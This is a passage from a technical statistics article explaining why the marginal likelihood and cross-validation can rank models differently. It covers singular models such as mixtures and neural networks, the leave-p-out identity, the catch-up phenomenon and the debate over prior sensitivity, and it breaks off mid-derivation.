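# Bayesian model selection in non-identifiable models: why marginal likelihood and cross-validation can disagree

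## The two scores and what it means for parameters not to be identified

Bayesian model selection means choosing between probability models of the same data, where each model has a prior distribution over its unknown parameters. Statisticians mainly use two scores to do this. The marginal likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the data before it is fitted. Cross-validation measures how well the fitted model predicts observations that were not used to fit it. The two scores often rank models in the same order, but not always. The standard formulas for approximating the scores also fail in models where many parameter values describe the same distribution, and such models are common.

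### The two scores

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x\mid\theta)$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$, which is usually a list of $d$ numbers. The prior $\varphi(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over $\theta$ that expresses which values the analyst finds plausible before seeing any data. Let $X^n$ stand for a sample of $n$ independent observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from a true distribution $q(x)$, which nobody knows. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the sample to give the posterior distribution,

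$$p(\theta\mid X^n)=\frac{\varphi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid\theta)}{p(X^n)}.$$

To predict a new observation $x$, a Bayesian averages the model's predictions over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(x\mid X^n)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid X^n)\,d\theta.$$

The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the marginal likelihood,

$$p(X^n)=\int \varphi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta,$$

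and it measures how probable the model, prior included, made the data that in fact arrived. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, describes it as the prior mean of the likelihood function; other names for it are the evidence and the integrated likelihood. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds between the models gives the posterior odds. The marginal likelihood therefore leads directly to the probability that each candidate is true, provided that the analyst accepts the priors and that one of the candidates really is true. Mattei points out that the last condition is often too optimistic.

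It is easier to work with logarithms. The free energy, a term from statistical physics, is

$$F_n=-\log p(X^n),$$

so a lower free energy means a higher marginal likelihood. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat between two models is a Bayes factor of about 2.7.

The generalization loss measures how badly the fitted model predicts one further observation from the same source, on average:

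$$G_n=-\mathbb{E}_X[\log p(X\mid X^n)].$$

The expectation runs over the unknown $q$, so nobody can compute $G_n$ from data. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) estimates it by treating each observation in turn as the new one:

$$C_n=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i\mid X^n\setminus X_i),$$

where $X^n\setminus X_i$ is the sample without $X_i$. The expected value of $C_n$ is exactly the expected generalization loss of a model fitted to $n-1$ observations. One point of scale matters when comparing numbers: $F_n$ is a total over the whole sample, while $G_n$ and $C_n$ are averages per observation, so the quantity to set beside $F_n$ is $nC_n$.

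Both scores favor models close to the true distribution. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) writes each expected score as a constant that does not depend on the model plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the free energy, this is the divergence from the true distribution of the whole sample to the model's marginal likelihood. For the generalization loss, it is the divergence from the true distribution of one new observation to the posterior predictive distribution. A model and prior that matched the truth perfectly would minimize both scores, but a model whose parameters must be learned from the data cannot match the distribution of the whole sample. Watanabe notes that, among realistic candidates, the pair of model and prior that minimizes one score generally differs from the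 pair that minimizes the other.

### AIC, BIC and the Laplace approximation

Computing either score exactly means integrating over all of $\theta$, in the case of LOO once for every observation. Two cheap formulas have long stood in for the integrals. Both start from the average minus log likelihood on the sample,

$$L_n(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i\mid\theta),$$

and from its minimizer $\hat\theta$, the maximum likelihood estimate. On the scales used above, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

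$$\mathrm{AIC}=L_n(\hat\theta)+\frac dn,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=nL_n(\hat\theta)+\frac d2\log n.$$

Software usually reports $2n$ times this AIC and twice this BIC, which changes no ranking.

AIC approximates the generalization loss. The fit $L_n(\hat\theta)$ is too optimistic because $\hat\theta$ was fitted to the same data, and the term $d/n$ corrects for this. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that cross-validation and AIC have the same objective, the expected log likelihood on new data. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, connected the two formally for large samples. BIC approximates the free energy. Over the whole sample, AIC adds one nat per parameter and BIC adds half of $\log n$, which is 2.3 nats at 100 observations and 3.5 at 1,000. BIC's penalty is larger than AIC's when there are eight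 or more observations.

The BIC penalty comes from the Laplace approximation, a way of replacing a sharply peaked integral by a Gaussian one. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, outline the argument. Write the marginal likelihood as

$$p(X^n)=\int\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

When $n$ is large, the integrand is negligible except close to $\hat\theta$. In that small neighbourhood the prior is nearly constant, and $L_n$ is nearly a quadratic bowl,

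$$L_n(\theta)\approx L_n(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}H(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_n$ at $\hat\theta$. The integral of the resulting Gaussian has a closed form, and taking minus its logarithm gives

$$F_n\approx nL_n(\hat\theta)+\frac d2\log n-\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\det H-\log\varphi(\hat\theta).$$

BIC keeps the first two terms and drops the other three, which do not grow with the sample. The two terms it keeps do not depend on the prior, and Schwarz (1978) presented this as an advantage when he introduced the criterion in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*. The marginal likelihood does depend on the prior, through $-\log\varphi(\hat\theta)$, and this term can be large when the prior is very spread out.

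The term $\frac d2\log n$ also has a geometric explanation, which the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out. After $n$ observations the posterior occupies a ball around the best parameter with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. The prior probability of such a ball in $d$ dimensions is of order $n^{-d/2}$. The penalty is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it is larger when a smaller share of the prior lies near the best parameter.

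All of this assumes a single best parameter at which the Hessian is invertible, so that the loss rises in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, $\det H$ is zero and the approximation gives an infinite marginal likelihood, although the true integral is finite. AIC depends on the same assumption, because its correction $d/n$ comes from the large-sample normal distribution of $\hat\theta$ around one best value.

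### Regular and singular models

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. Whether the Laplace argument holds depends on something slightly different, namely the shape of the expected loss

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_X[\log p(X\mid\theta)]$$

around its lowest points. The parameters that minimize $L$ are the best parameters. If one of them reproduces $q$ exactly, the true distribution is realizable by the model. If there is only one best parameter and the Hessian of $L$ is positive definite there, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, the model is regular. Otherwise it is singular.

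These definitions depend on both the model and the truth. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) also gives a definition that depends on the model alone, under which a model is regular only if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter value. (The Fisher information at a parameter is the Hessian of the expected loss when that parameter is the truth.) The definitions that depend on the truth are more useful for model selection, because the same model can behave quite differently on different data.

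**Duplicated solutions.** Suppose each observation comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is $\mu_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\mu_2$ otherwise. The parameters $(\alpha,\mu_1,\mu_2)$ and $(1-\alpha,\mu_2,\mu_1)$ give the same distribution because they differ only in how the components are labelled. With $K$ components there are $K!$ such copies. Strictly speaking, this makes the model singular, but the effect on the marginal likelihood is small. If the data really come from $K$ distinct components, each copy is a separate minimum around which the loss is approximately quadratic, so the Laplace approximation works at each one. The marginal likelihood is then $K!$ times the contribution of one copy. This lowers the free energy by $\log K!$, which is 0.7 nats for two components and does not grow with $n$.

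A simulation by Drton and Plummer supports this. They drew 200 datasets at each of six sample sizes between 50 and 100 from a mixture with means at −2 and 2, and computed the marginal likelihood of the two-component model by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. They divided it by the likelihood under the true distribution and plotted twice the logarithm of the ratio against $\log n$. BIC predicts a slope of −3 for this three-parameter model, and the fitted slope was −2.98.

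**Continuous redundancy.** The simplest example is a model in which $Y$ is normal with mean $ab$ and variance 1, where $a$ and $b$ are both unknown. Only the product affects the data. If the true distribution is normal with mean $c$ and variance 1, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-c)^2.$$

When $c$ is not zero, the best parameters form the smooth curve $ab=c$, a hyperbola. The Hessian at a point on the curve is

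$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $a^2b^2-a^2b^2=0$. The loss is flat along the curve and rises only across it. BIC counts two parameters, yet the data can pin down only one number. Here the remedy is simple enough. Near the truth the analyst can replace the pair $(a,b)$ by the single parameter $\mu=ab$, which gives a regular model with one parameter and a prior that follows from the priors on $a$ and $b$.

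**Best-parameter sets that cross themselves.** Now let the true mean be 0. The excess loss becomes

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2b^2,$$

which is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$. The best parameters are the two coordinate axes, and they cross at the origin. At a point $(a,0)$ on the horizontal axis the loss still curves upward in the $b$ direction, with second derivative $a^2$, but that curvature shrinks as the point approaches the origin. At the origin every second derivative vanishes. Along the diagonal $a=b=t$ the loss is $\frac12t^4$, far flatter than any quadratic bowl. More data will not turn the posterior into a normal distribution, because it concentrates around a cross.

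In this case, the Laplace argument fails even if we replace $ab$ by $\mu$. If $a$ and $b$ have independent standard normal priors, the implied prior density of $\mu$ is infinite at $\mu=0$, so the argument now fails at the step that treats the prior as constant near the best parameter. The product model with true mean 0 is about as small as a singular model can be, but almost everything that goes wrong with BIC in larger models already happens in it.

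The normal mixture with one component too many has the same geometry. Suppose the data are standard normal and the model mixes a standard normal with a second component of weight $a$ and mean $\mu$. *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* shows that the excess loss near the origin is then about $\frac12a^2\mu^2$, so its zeros again form a cross. The extra component's mean is irrelevant on the arm where it has no weight ($a=0$), and its weight is irrelevant on the arm where it coincides with the existing component ($\mu=0$).

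Drton and Plummer repeated their simulation on standard normal data with the same two-component model and prior. The slope changed from −2.98 to about −1.62, while BIC still predicts −3. Large-sample theory for singular models predicts −1.5, because it replaces half the parameter count with a smaller number, the learning coefficient. The model had three parameters in both runs, so the parameter count alone cannot determine the penalty. This is a problem when choosing the number of components, because the candidates nearly always include some with more components than the data require.

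### Which models are singular

Many commonly used models are singular. Watanabe lists neural networks, normal and binomial mixtures, reduced-rank regression, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models. Drton and Plummer add factor analysis and latent class models. Watanabe argues that a model designed to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

Several of these models contain a larger version of the product model. Reduced-rank regression predicts several outcomes at once through a coefficient matrix of limited rank, which is a product $BA$ of two thinner matrices. Replacing $B$ by $BM$ and $A$ by $M^{-1}A$, for any invertible $M$, does not change any prediction. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few unobserved factors. When there are two or more factors, rotating them does not change the distribution of the measurements. A hidden Markov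 model, which describes a sequence through unobserved states that change over time, has interchangeable state labels and can have more states than are needed to fit the data.

Neural networks have every kind of identification failure at once. Exchanging two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, gives different parameters but the same function. If a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged, which is a continuous redundancy. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights, just as $b$ can take any value when $a=0$.

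### Real disagreement and bad approximation

The two scores can disagree even when the model is regular and the marginal likelihood is exact. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, simulated 100 observations from a straight line with known noise and compared a constant, a line and a parabola. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and the quadratic coefficient, the marginal likelihood was highest for the line, the correct model. When they raised that variance to 10,000, the log marginal likelihood was −158.82 for the constant and −160.81 for the line, a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of the wrong model. Under the same vague prior, a form of cross-validation that always trains on at least 90 of the 100 observations scored the line higher, at −149.35 compared with −153.06 for the constant.

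This comparison used no shortcut formula, and the straight-line model has one best parameter value and an invertible Hessian. The prior lowered the line's marginal likelihood by spreading probability over absurdly steep slopes. It hardly affected the cross-validation score, because 90 observations had already overridden it. Better computation would not make the two scores agree, so an analyst who meets such a conflict has to decide which quantity matters for the purpose at hand.

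BIC and cross-validation may disagree in a singular model because BIC approximates the marginal likelihood poorly. For the two-component mixture fitted to standard normal data, BIC subtracts $1.5\log n$ from the log likelihood, while the penalty in the exact marginal likelihood is $0.75\log n$ to leading order. At 100 observations the excess is about 3.5 nats, which changes a Bayes factor by a factor of roughly 30. If BIC then selects one component where LOO selects two, the exact marginal likelihood may well favor two as well. AIC can similarly misestimate predictive loss. To find out whether the scores themselves conflict, the analyst has to compute them exactly or use estimates that do not rely on an invertible Hessian, such as WAIC for the generalization loss and WBIC for the free energy.

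## The marginal likelihood as a sum of predictions made from the prior onward

In the straight-line simulation of Fong and Holmes, the marginal likelihood and LOO disagreed even though neither was computed with a shortcut formula. They disagreed because they score different predictions. The marginal likelihood adds up how well the model predicts each observation from the ones before it, starting with a prediction from the prior alone, whereas LOO adds up how well the model predicts each observation from all the others.

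### Predicting one observation at a time

Suppose the model has seen the first $i-1$ observations and must predict the next. Substituting the posterior into the formula for the posterior predictive distribution gives

$$p(X_i\mid X^{i-1})=\frac{\int\varphi(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{i}p(X_j\mid\theta)\,d\theta}{\int\varphi(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}p(X_j\mid\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{p(X^i)}{p(X^{i-1})}.$$

Each prediction is a ratio of two successive marginal likelihoods. When we multiply the ratios for $i=1,\dots,n$, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is 1 because no data have arrived yet. Taking minus the logarithm,

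$$F_n=-\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(X_i\mid X^{i-1}).$$

The first term uses the prior predictive distribution $\int p(x\mid\theta)\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$, and the last uses a posterior based on $n-1$ observations. All $n$ terms have the same weight.

We can check this with coin tosses. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the predictive probability of heads after $h$ heads in $k$ tosses is $(h+1)/(k+2)$. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, the three predictions are $\frac12$, $\frac23$ and $\frac14$, and their product is $\frac1{12}$. Direct integration gives the same result, $\int_0^1\theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac1{12}$. Reordering the tosses changes the individual predictions but not their product. If the tail comes first, the predictions are $\frac12$, $\frac13$ and $\frac12$, and their product is still $\frac1{12}$.

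The same ratio gives an exact formula for LOO. The probability of $X_i$ given all the other observations is the marginal likelihood of the full sample divided by that of the sample without $X_i$, so

$$C_n=F_n-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nF(X^n\setminus X_i),$$

where $F(X^n\setminus X_i)$ is the free energy of the reduced sample. LOO is therefore the average rise in free energy when the final observation joins the other $n-1$. Statisticians also use this relation for computation. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) describes a method that scores a whole held-out group of observations as a difference of two log marginal likelihoods. It estimates both by bridge sampling, a simulation technique for integrals of this kind.

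### The leave-p-out identity

The chain rule can be written without choosing an order for the data. Hold out $p$ of the $n$ observations, fit the model to the remaining $n-p$, and average the minus log predictive probability of each held-out observation taken singly. Then average over all $\binom np$ ways of choosing the held-out set. Call the result $C_n^{(p)}$. When $p=1$ this is LOO, and when $p=n$ the model has no training data and predicts every observation from the prior. Fong and Holmes proved that

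$$F_n=\sum_{p=1}^nC_n^{(p)}.$$

The proof needs only that the total does not depend on the order of the observations. The chain rule gives $F_n$ for each of the $n!$ orderings of the sample, so the average over all orderings is also $F_n$. Across these orderings, every subset of $i-1$ observations comes before position $i$ equally often, and for each subset, every remaining observation appears at position $i$ equally often. The average term at position $i$ is therefore the leave-$p$-out score with $p=n-i+1$.

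For two observations we can check this by hand:

$$C_2^{(1)}=-\tfrac12\left[\log p(X_1\mid X_2)+\log p(X_2\mid X_1)\right],$$

$$C_2^{(2)}=-\tfrac12\left[\log p(X_1)+\log p(X_2)\right].$$

Adding the LOO and leave-two-out scores combines $p(X_1)$ with $p(X_2\mid X_1)$ and $p(X_2)$ with $p(X_1\mid X_2)$. Each pair multiplies to $p(X_1,X_2)$, so the sum is $-\log p(X_1,X_2)=F_2$. For one head and one tail under the uniform prior, the LOO score is $\log3$ and the leave-two-out score is $\log2$. They add up to $\log6$, which is the negative log of the marginal likelihood $\int_0^1\theta(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\frac16$.

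The sum covers all $2^n-1$ possible held-out sets, far too many to evaluate separately, but a single integral gives its value. The sum also puts considerable weight on predictions from very little data. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from models trained on less than 5% of the sample on average.

### The area under the learning curve

An exact relation also links the free energy to the generalization loss. By the chain rule, the free energy rises by $-\log p(X_{n+1}\mid X^n)$ when one more observation arrives. The average of this quantity over a new observation from the true distribution is the generalization loss, by definition. Averaging over the first $n$ observations as well gives the identity stated by Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*:

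$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}]-\mathbb{E}[F_n].$$

Summing the increments from an empty sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}[G_k],$$

where $G_0$ is the loss of the prior predictive distribution.

A model's learning curve plots its expected generalization loss against the number of training observations. The expected free energy at sample size $n$ is the sum of the curve's values from 0 to $n-1$, while the expected value of LOO is the curve's value at $n-1$. The marginal likelihood therefore reflects how well the model predicts at every sample size along the way, whereas LOO measures only how well it predicts at the end.

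If one model's curve lies below the other's at every sample size, that model has both the smaller area and the lower endpoint, so the scores agree in expectation. They can conflict only when the curves cross. The leave-p-out identity gives a similar condition for a single dataset. If model A has the lower free energy and model B has the lower LOO, then A must have the lower $C_n^{(p)}$ for some $p > 1$, which means that A predicted better from a smaller training set. Crossing does not guarantee a conflict, because A's total advantage at small sample sizes must also exceed B's total advantage at larger ones.

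### What coherence does and does not justify

Is there a reason to prefer the total? Fong and Holmes offer one in a theorem about coherence. They consider a broad family of predictive scores built from any loss $\ell(\theta,x)$ that measures how badly parameter $\theta$ fits observation $x$. The analyst updates beliefs by multiplying the prior by $e^{-w\ell(\theta,x)}$, where $w$ is a fixed positive weight, and scores each new observation by

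$$\log\int g(\ell(\theta,x))\,p(\theta\mid\text{past data})\,d\theta$$

for some continuous decreasing function $g$. Ordinary Bayesian inference is the case where the loss is the minus log likelihood and $w=1$. The score is coherent if adding it up one observation at a time always gives the same answer as scoring the whole sample at once from the prior, with the losses of the observations added together. This has to hold for every prior and every sample size.

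The only coherent choice is $g(\ell)=e^{-w\ell}$. If the prior puts all its weight on one parameter value, coherence requires $g(\ell_1)g(\ell_2)=g(\ell_1+\ell_2)$, and the decreasing continuous functions with this property are exponentials. If the prior is spread over two parameter values, coherence also requires the rate of the exponential to equal the $w$ used in updating. In ordinary Bayesian inference, $g$ turns the loss back into the likelihood, and the total score is the log marginal likelihood. The result does not require the model to be true.

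The theorem supports scoring predictions by their log predictive probability, which LOO does too. It also shows that an analyst must use the marginal likelihood to get a running total that does not depend on how the data arrive. This is an advantage when evidence accumulates over several studies, because the Bayes factor from the first study, multiplied by the Bayes factor from the second with priors updated on the first, equals the Bayes factor from both together.

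But coherence is a condition on how scores add up. It gives no reason to think that the total is the right guide to the next prediction, and it does not improve a poor prior. LOO does not depend on the order of the data either, but it is not additive, since LOO on 100 observations is not the sum of a score for the first 50 and a score for the rest. An analyst who wants to know how well a model predicts after 100 observations has no obvious need for an additive score.

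### Early losses that later predictions have not repaid

The straight-line simulation shows how much a few early predictions can matter. The true slope was 0.5, yet with a prior variance of 10,000 on the slope the marginal likelihood preferred the constant. The cumulative cross-validation score that Fong and Holmes set beside it adds up the leave-p-out scores only after a training phase, here of ten observations. Subtracting that score from the log marginal likelihood separates the first ten predictions from the other ninety, averaged over all orders of the data:

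| Model | Prior variance of the slope | First 10 predictions | Other 90 predictions | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | no slope | −20.4 | −138.4 | −158.8 |
| Line | 0.1 | −20.2 | −135.4 | −155.6 |
| Line | 1 | −20.6 | −135.7 | −156.3 |
| Line | 10,000 | −25.0 | −135.8 | −160.8 |

Under the vague prior, the line falls 4.6 nats behind the constant over the first ten predictions, then regains 2.6 nats over the other ninety and finishes 2.0 nats behind. Changing the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 lowers the line's log score by 4.4 nats over the first ten predictions and by about 0.1 over the rest. Ten training observations are therefore enough for cumulative cross-validation to pick the line under every prior tested. A larger variance would make the line's marginal likelihood arbitrarily low.

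The same thing happened with real data. Fong and Holmes fitted a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to 332 cases from a standard dataset on diabetes among the Pima people. They asked whether to include a measure of family history alongside blood glucose and blood pressure. With a moderately wide prior, the log marginal likelihood favored including it by 1.07 nats. When they made the prior variance ten times larger, it favored the smaller model by 0.05 nats. The posterior distribution of the family-history coefficient looked the same under both priors. The cumulative score after training on a tenth of the data favored the larger model in both cases, by 1.50 nats with the first prior and 1.36 with the wider one.

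A prior need not look absurd to cause this. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, generated 100 observations from a curve of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(a_k\sin kx+b_k\cos kx\right)$$

with $D=9$ and normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They compared the correct order-9 model, which has 18 coefficients, with an order-3 model that has 6 and cannot reproduce the curve exactly. Every coefficient had a standard normal prior. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the order-3 model and 28.9 for the order-9 model, a lead of almost 25 nats for the wrong one. Yet the order-9 model made better predictions once it had seen about 50 observations. The marginal likelihood did not switch to it until $n=297$. Between those two sample sizes, anyone who used the marginal likelihood to choose a predictor would have chosen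 the worse one.

Lotfi and colleagues also scored only the predictions made after the first 85 observations, averaged over 200 random orders. The order-9 model then led 28.9 to 11.45, a lead of more than a nat per observation. At that rate, it would close a 25-nat gap long before observation 297. The two figures may come from different datasets or settings, so the direction of the reversal is more certain than its exact timing.

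*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) calls this delay the catch-up phenomenon and illustrates it with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, predicted one character at a time. One model predicts each character from the character before it, and the other from the previous two. Both have uniform priors on their transition probabilities. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits (28,000 nats), because the larger model had many more probabilities to learn. The larger model then predicted better, but it did not erase the deficit until about character 310,000. For the roughly 210,000 characters in between, the marginal likelihood favored the simpler model, although it was by then the worse predictor. Averaging the two models by their posterior probabilities did not help, because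 nearly all the weight stayed on the simpler one.

These conflicts can arise even when all parameters are identifiable, because they require only that two learning curves cross. The straight-line model is regular. The Fourier model's sines and cosines are linearly independent, so different coefficients always give different curves, although 100 noisy observations determine some coefficients only weakly. The transition probabilities of a Markov chain are identifiable as long as the chain visits every state.

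The identities above also hold in singular models, because they follow from Bayes' theorem and contain only predictive probabilities, which do not change when several parameter values describe the same distribution. Non-identifiability can change the shape of a learning curve, but the free energy is still the area under the curve.

### Leaving out the early predictions

If the early terms cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to drop them. Choose a number $t$ of training observations, and score the model only on the rest:

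$$-\log p(X_{t+1},\dots,X_n\mid X^t)=-\sum_{i=t+1}^n\log p(X_i\mid X^{i-1})=F_n-F_t.$$

Lotfi and colleagues call the corresponding log probability the conditional marginal likelihood. It is an ordinary log marginal likelihood for the later observations, with the posterior from the first $t$ as its prior. It is also easier to estimate by simulation, because draws from that posterior are far more likely to fit the remaining data than draws from the original prior.

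The value depends on which observations come first, so it is better to average over many orders. The average over all orders is

$$\sum_{p=1}^{n-t}C_n^{(p)},$$

which is Fong and Holmes's cumulative cross-validation score. With $t=0$ it is the free energy and with $t=n-1$ it is LOO, so the analyst can move gradually from one score to the other. Fong and Holmes suggest training on a tenth or a half of the data as reasonable defaults, but they say that the choice depends on the situation. They also warn that the average over splits can be unstable. If half of a set of binary observations are zeros, a few splits will train almost entirely on zeros and then predict the ones extremely badly. A median or a trimmed mean may behave better.

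The idea of setting aside some data to limit the prior's influence is older. Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, explain the problem that led them to it. Many standard noninformative priors, such as a flat prior over the whole real line, are improper, meaning they do not integrate to 1. The height of a flat prior is arbitrary, and multiplying it by five leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies the marginal likelihood by five. When two models have different numbers of parameters, the Bayes factor between them therefore depends on an arbitrary constant.

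Replacing the flat prior by a very wide normal distribution does not solve this. Berger and Pericchi compare a normal distribution with mean 0 and one with unknown mean, both with variance 1. If the unknown mean has a normal prior with a large variance $K$, the Bayes factor in favor of the unknown mean is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}\,e^{z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is the sample mean multiplied by $\sqrt n$. The answer depends strongly on $K$, which the analyst chose only to be large. They advise against arbitrary vague priors of this kind in model selection altogether.

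Their solution is the intrinsic Bayes factor. Take a training sample $s$ just large enough to turn the improper priors of all the models into proper posteriors, and compare the models on the rest of the data. By the chain rule, the resulting Bayes factor is

$$\frac{B(X^n)}{B(s)},$$

where $B$ is the Bayes factor computed directly from the improper priors. The arbitrary constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. To avoid dependence on one training sample, Berger and Pericchi average over all the smallest usable ones, with an arithmetic mean or a median. For a normal mean with unknown variance, any two distinct observations will do. Averaging the logarithms instead gives the form of Fong and Holmes's score, except that they use a much larger training set and apply the method to proper priors as well.

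With ordinary Bayes factors, the factor for model A over C equals the factor for A over B times the factor for B over C. Dropping terms can break this equality for the intrinsic Bayes factor. Fong and Holmes's version preserves it by giving each model its own score, but that score is no longer a total for the whole sample.

The early predictions also account for much of the penalty on unnecessary parameters. In the straight-line simulation with a prior variance of 1, the marginal likelihood favored the line over the parabola by 1.54 nats. When only predictions based on at least 90 observations were counted, the cumulative score, rescaled to the full sample, favored the line by only 0.16 nats. By then the data had determined the unnecessary quadratic coefficient precisely enough that it did little harm to the predictions.

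The conditional marginal likelihood does not always select the best predictor either. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, points out that it is still an area under part of the learning curve, so if the curves of two models cross after the cut-off $t$, it can make the same mistake as the full marginal likelihood. Kirsch distinguishes two sources of predictive loss. Conflict between the prior and the data adds the most loss at small sample sizes and fades as data accumulate. Loss from misspecification, where the model does not contain the true distribution, remains however much data there are. The mistake is a risk when the model with the better-matched prior is also the more misspecified one. This is true of the order-3 Fourier model, though a cut-off at 85 observations was late enough to avoid the mistake in that case.

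### The reply that the early predictions test the prior

Many Bayesians do not consider the early terms a nuisance. A prior implies predictions about the data before any are observed, and the early terms measure how good those predictions are. On this view, a model with a slope prior of variance 10,000 should score low, because it assigned most of its probability to datasets nothing like the observed one. Lotfi and colleagues, who criticize the marginal likelihood on other grounds, agree that its sensitivity to the prior is not a defect, since it measures how probable the data were under that prior. They object to using it as a stand-in for the predictive performance of the fitted model.

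The reply is most convincing when the prior is part of the theory being tested. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* argues this for quantitative models in psychology, whose parameters often stand for psychological variables that researchers already have some theory about. A prior can express that theory formally. Two models with the same likelihood but different priors are then different hypotheses, and a score that can't distinguish them misses part of what the researcher wants to test. As an example, Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* compares a skeptical null hypothesis with several proponents' hypotheses. The null outpredicted an optimistic proponent's hypothesis by a factor of 26.2 and a conservative one by a factor of 5.0, so the data favored the conservative prior over the optimistic one by a factor of about 5.3.

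Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* argues that Bayes factors are coherent, giving the same result whether data are analyzed all at once, in batches or one at a time, precisely because they are sensitive to the prior. In the chain rule, the posterior after each observation is the prior for the next, so a score that ignored the prior could not use the information from earlier observations.

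The reply is weaker when nobody believes the prior. An analyst who sets a variance of 10,000 usually wants the data to decide, and has no theory that slopes near 100 are plausible. The first ten predictions then measure the effects of a default chosen for convenience. Van Erven and colleagues report that some subjective Bayesians dismissed the catch-up phenomenon as "garbage in, garbage out" and advised finding better models and priors. A sound calculation supports this advice. If the data really came from the analyst's average over models and priors, any rival forecaster would have probability at most $2^{-k}$ of beating that average by $k$ bits. A deficit of 40,000 bits is overwhelming evidence that the models or the priors are wrong. Van Erven and colleagues accept the calculation but answer that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people work with wrong models all the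 time. They propose a prior over sequences of models, which lets the forecaster switch from the simple model to the complex one soon after the complex one starts to predict better.

Sometimes a better prior is available. In the Fourier example the true coefficients at frequency $k$ had a standard deviation of $1/k^2$, so the standard normal prior was 81 times too wide at the ninth frequency. Lotfi and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could give the order-9 model a prior with the right standard deviations. Its fitted curve barely changed, but the model now predicted about as well as the order-3 model from small samples and as well as the original order-9 model from large ones. It also scored best on both the marginal likelihood and the conditional marginal likelihood.

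## How non-identified parameters change the complexity penalty

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, BIC's penalty of $\frac d2\log n$ measures how little prior probability lies close to the best parameter. The same reasoning works in a singular model, because it depends only on how much prior probability lies near the best parameters, whatever shape they form. However, that probability shrinks at a different rate as the sample grows.

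### Prior mass near the best parameters

Let $\theta_0$ be a best parameter and let $K(\theta)=L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)$ be the excess loss. Dividing the marginal likelihood by the likelihood at $\theta_0$ leaves

$$\frac{p(X^n)}{\prod_i p(X_i\mid\theta_0)}=\int\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nK_n(\theta)}\,d\theta,\qquad K_n(\theta)=L_n(\theta)-L_n(\theta_0).$$

On average over samples, $K_n$ equals $K$. Ignore the sampling noise for now and replace one by the other. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the parameters with $K(\theta)\le\varepsilon$. Since $e^{-nK}=\int_{nK}^\infty e^{-s}\,ds$, swapping the order of integration gives

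$$\int\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nK(\theta)}\,d\theta=\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds.$$

The right-hand side is an average of $V$ over tolerances around $1/n$. The evidence relative to the likelihood at the best parameter is therefore roughly $V(1/n)$, the prior mass of parameters whose excess loss is below $1/n$. Over the whole sample, the log-likelihood of such a parameter is less than about one nat below that of the best one, so the data can hardly rule it out.

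For a very wide class of models, $V$ behaves for small $\varepsilon$ like

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

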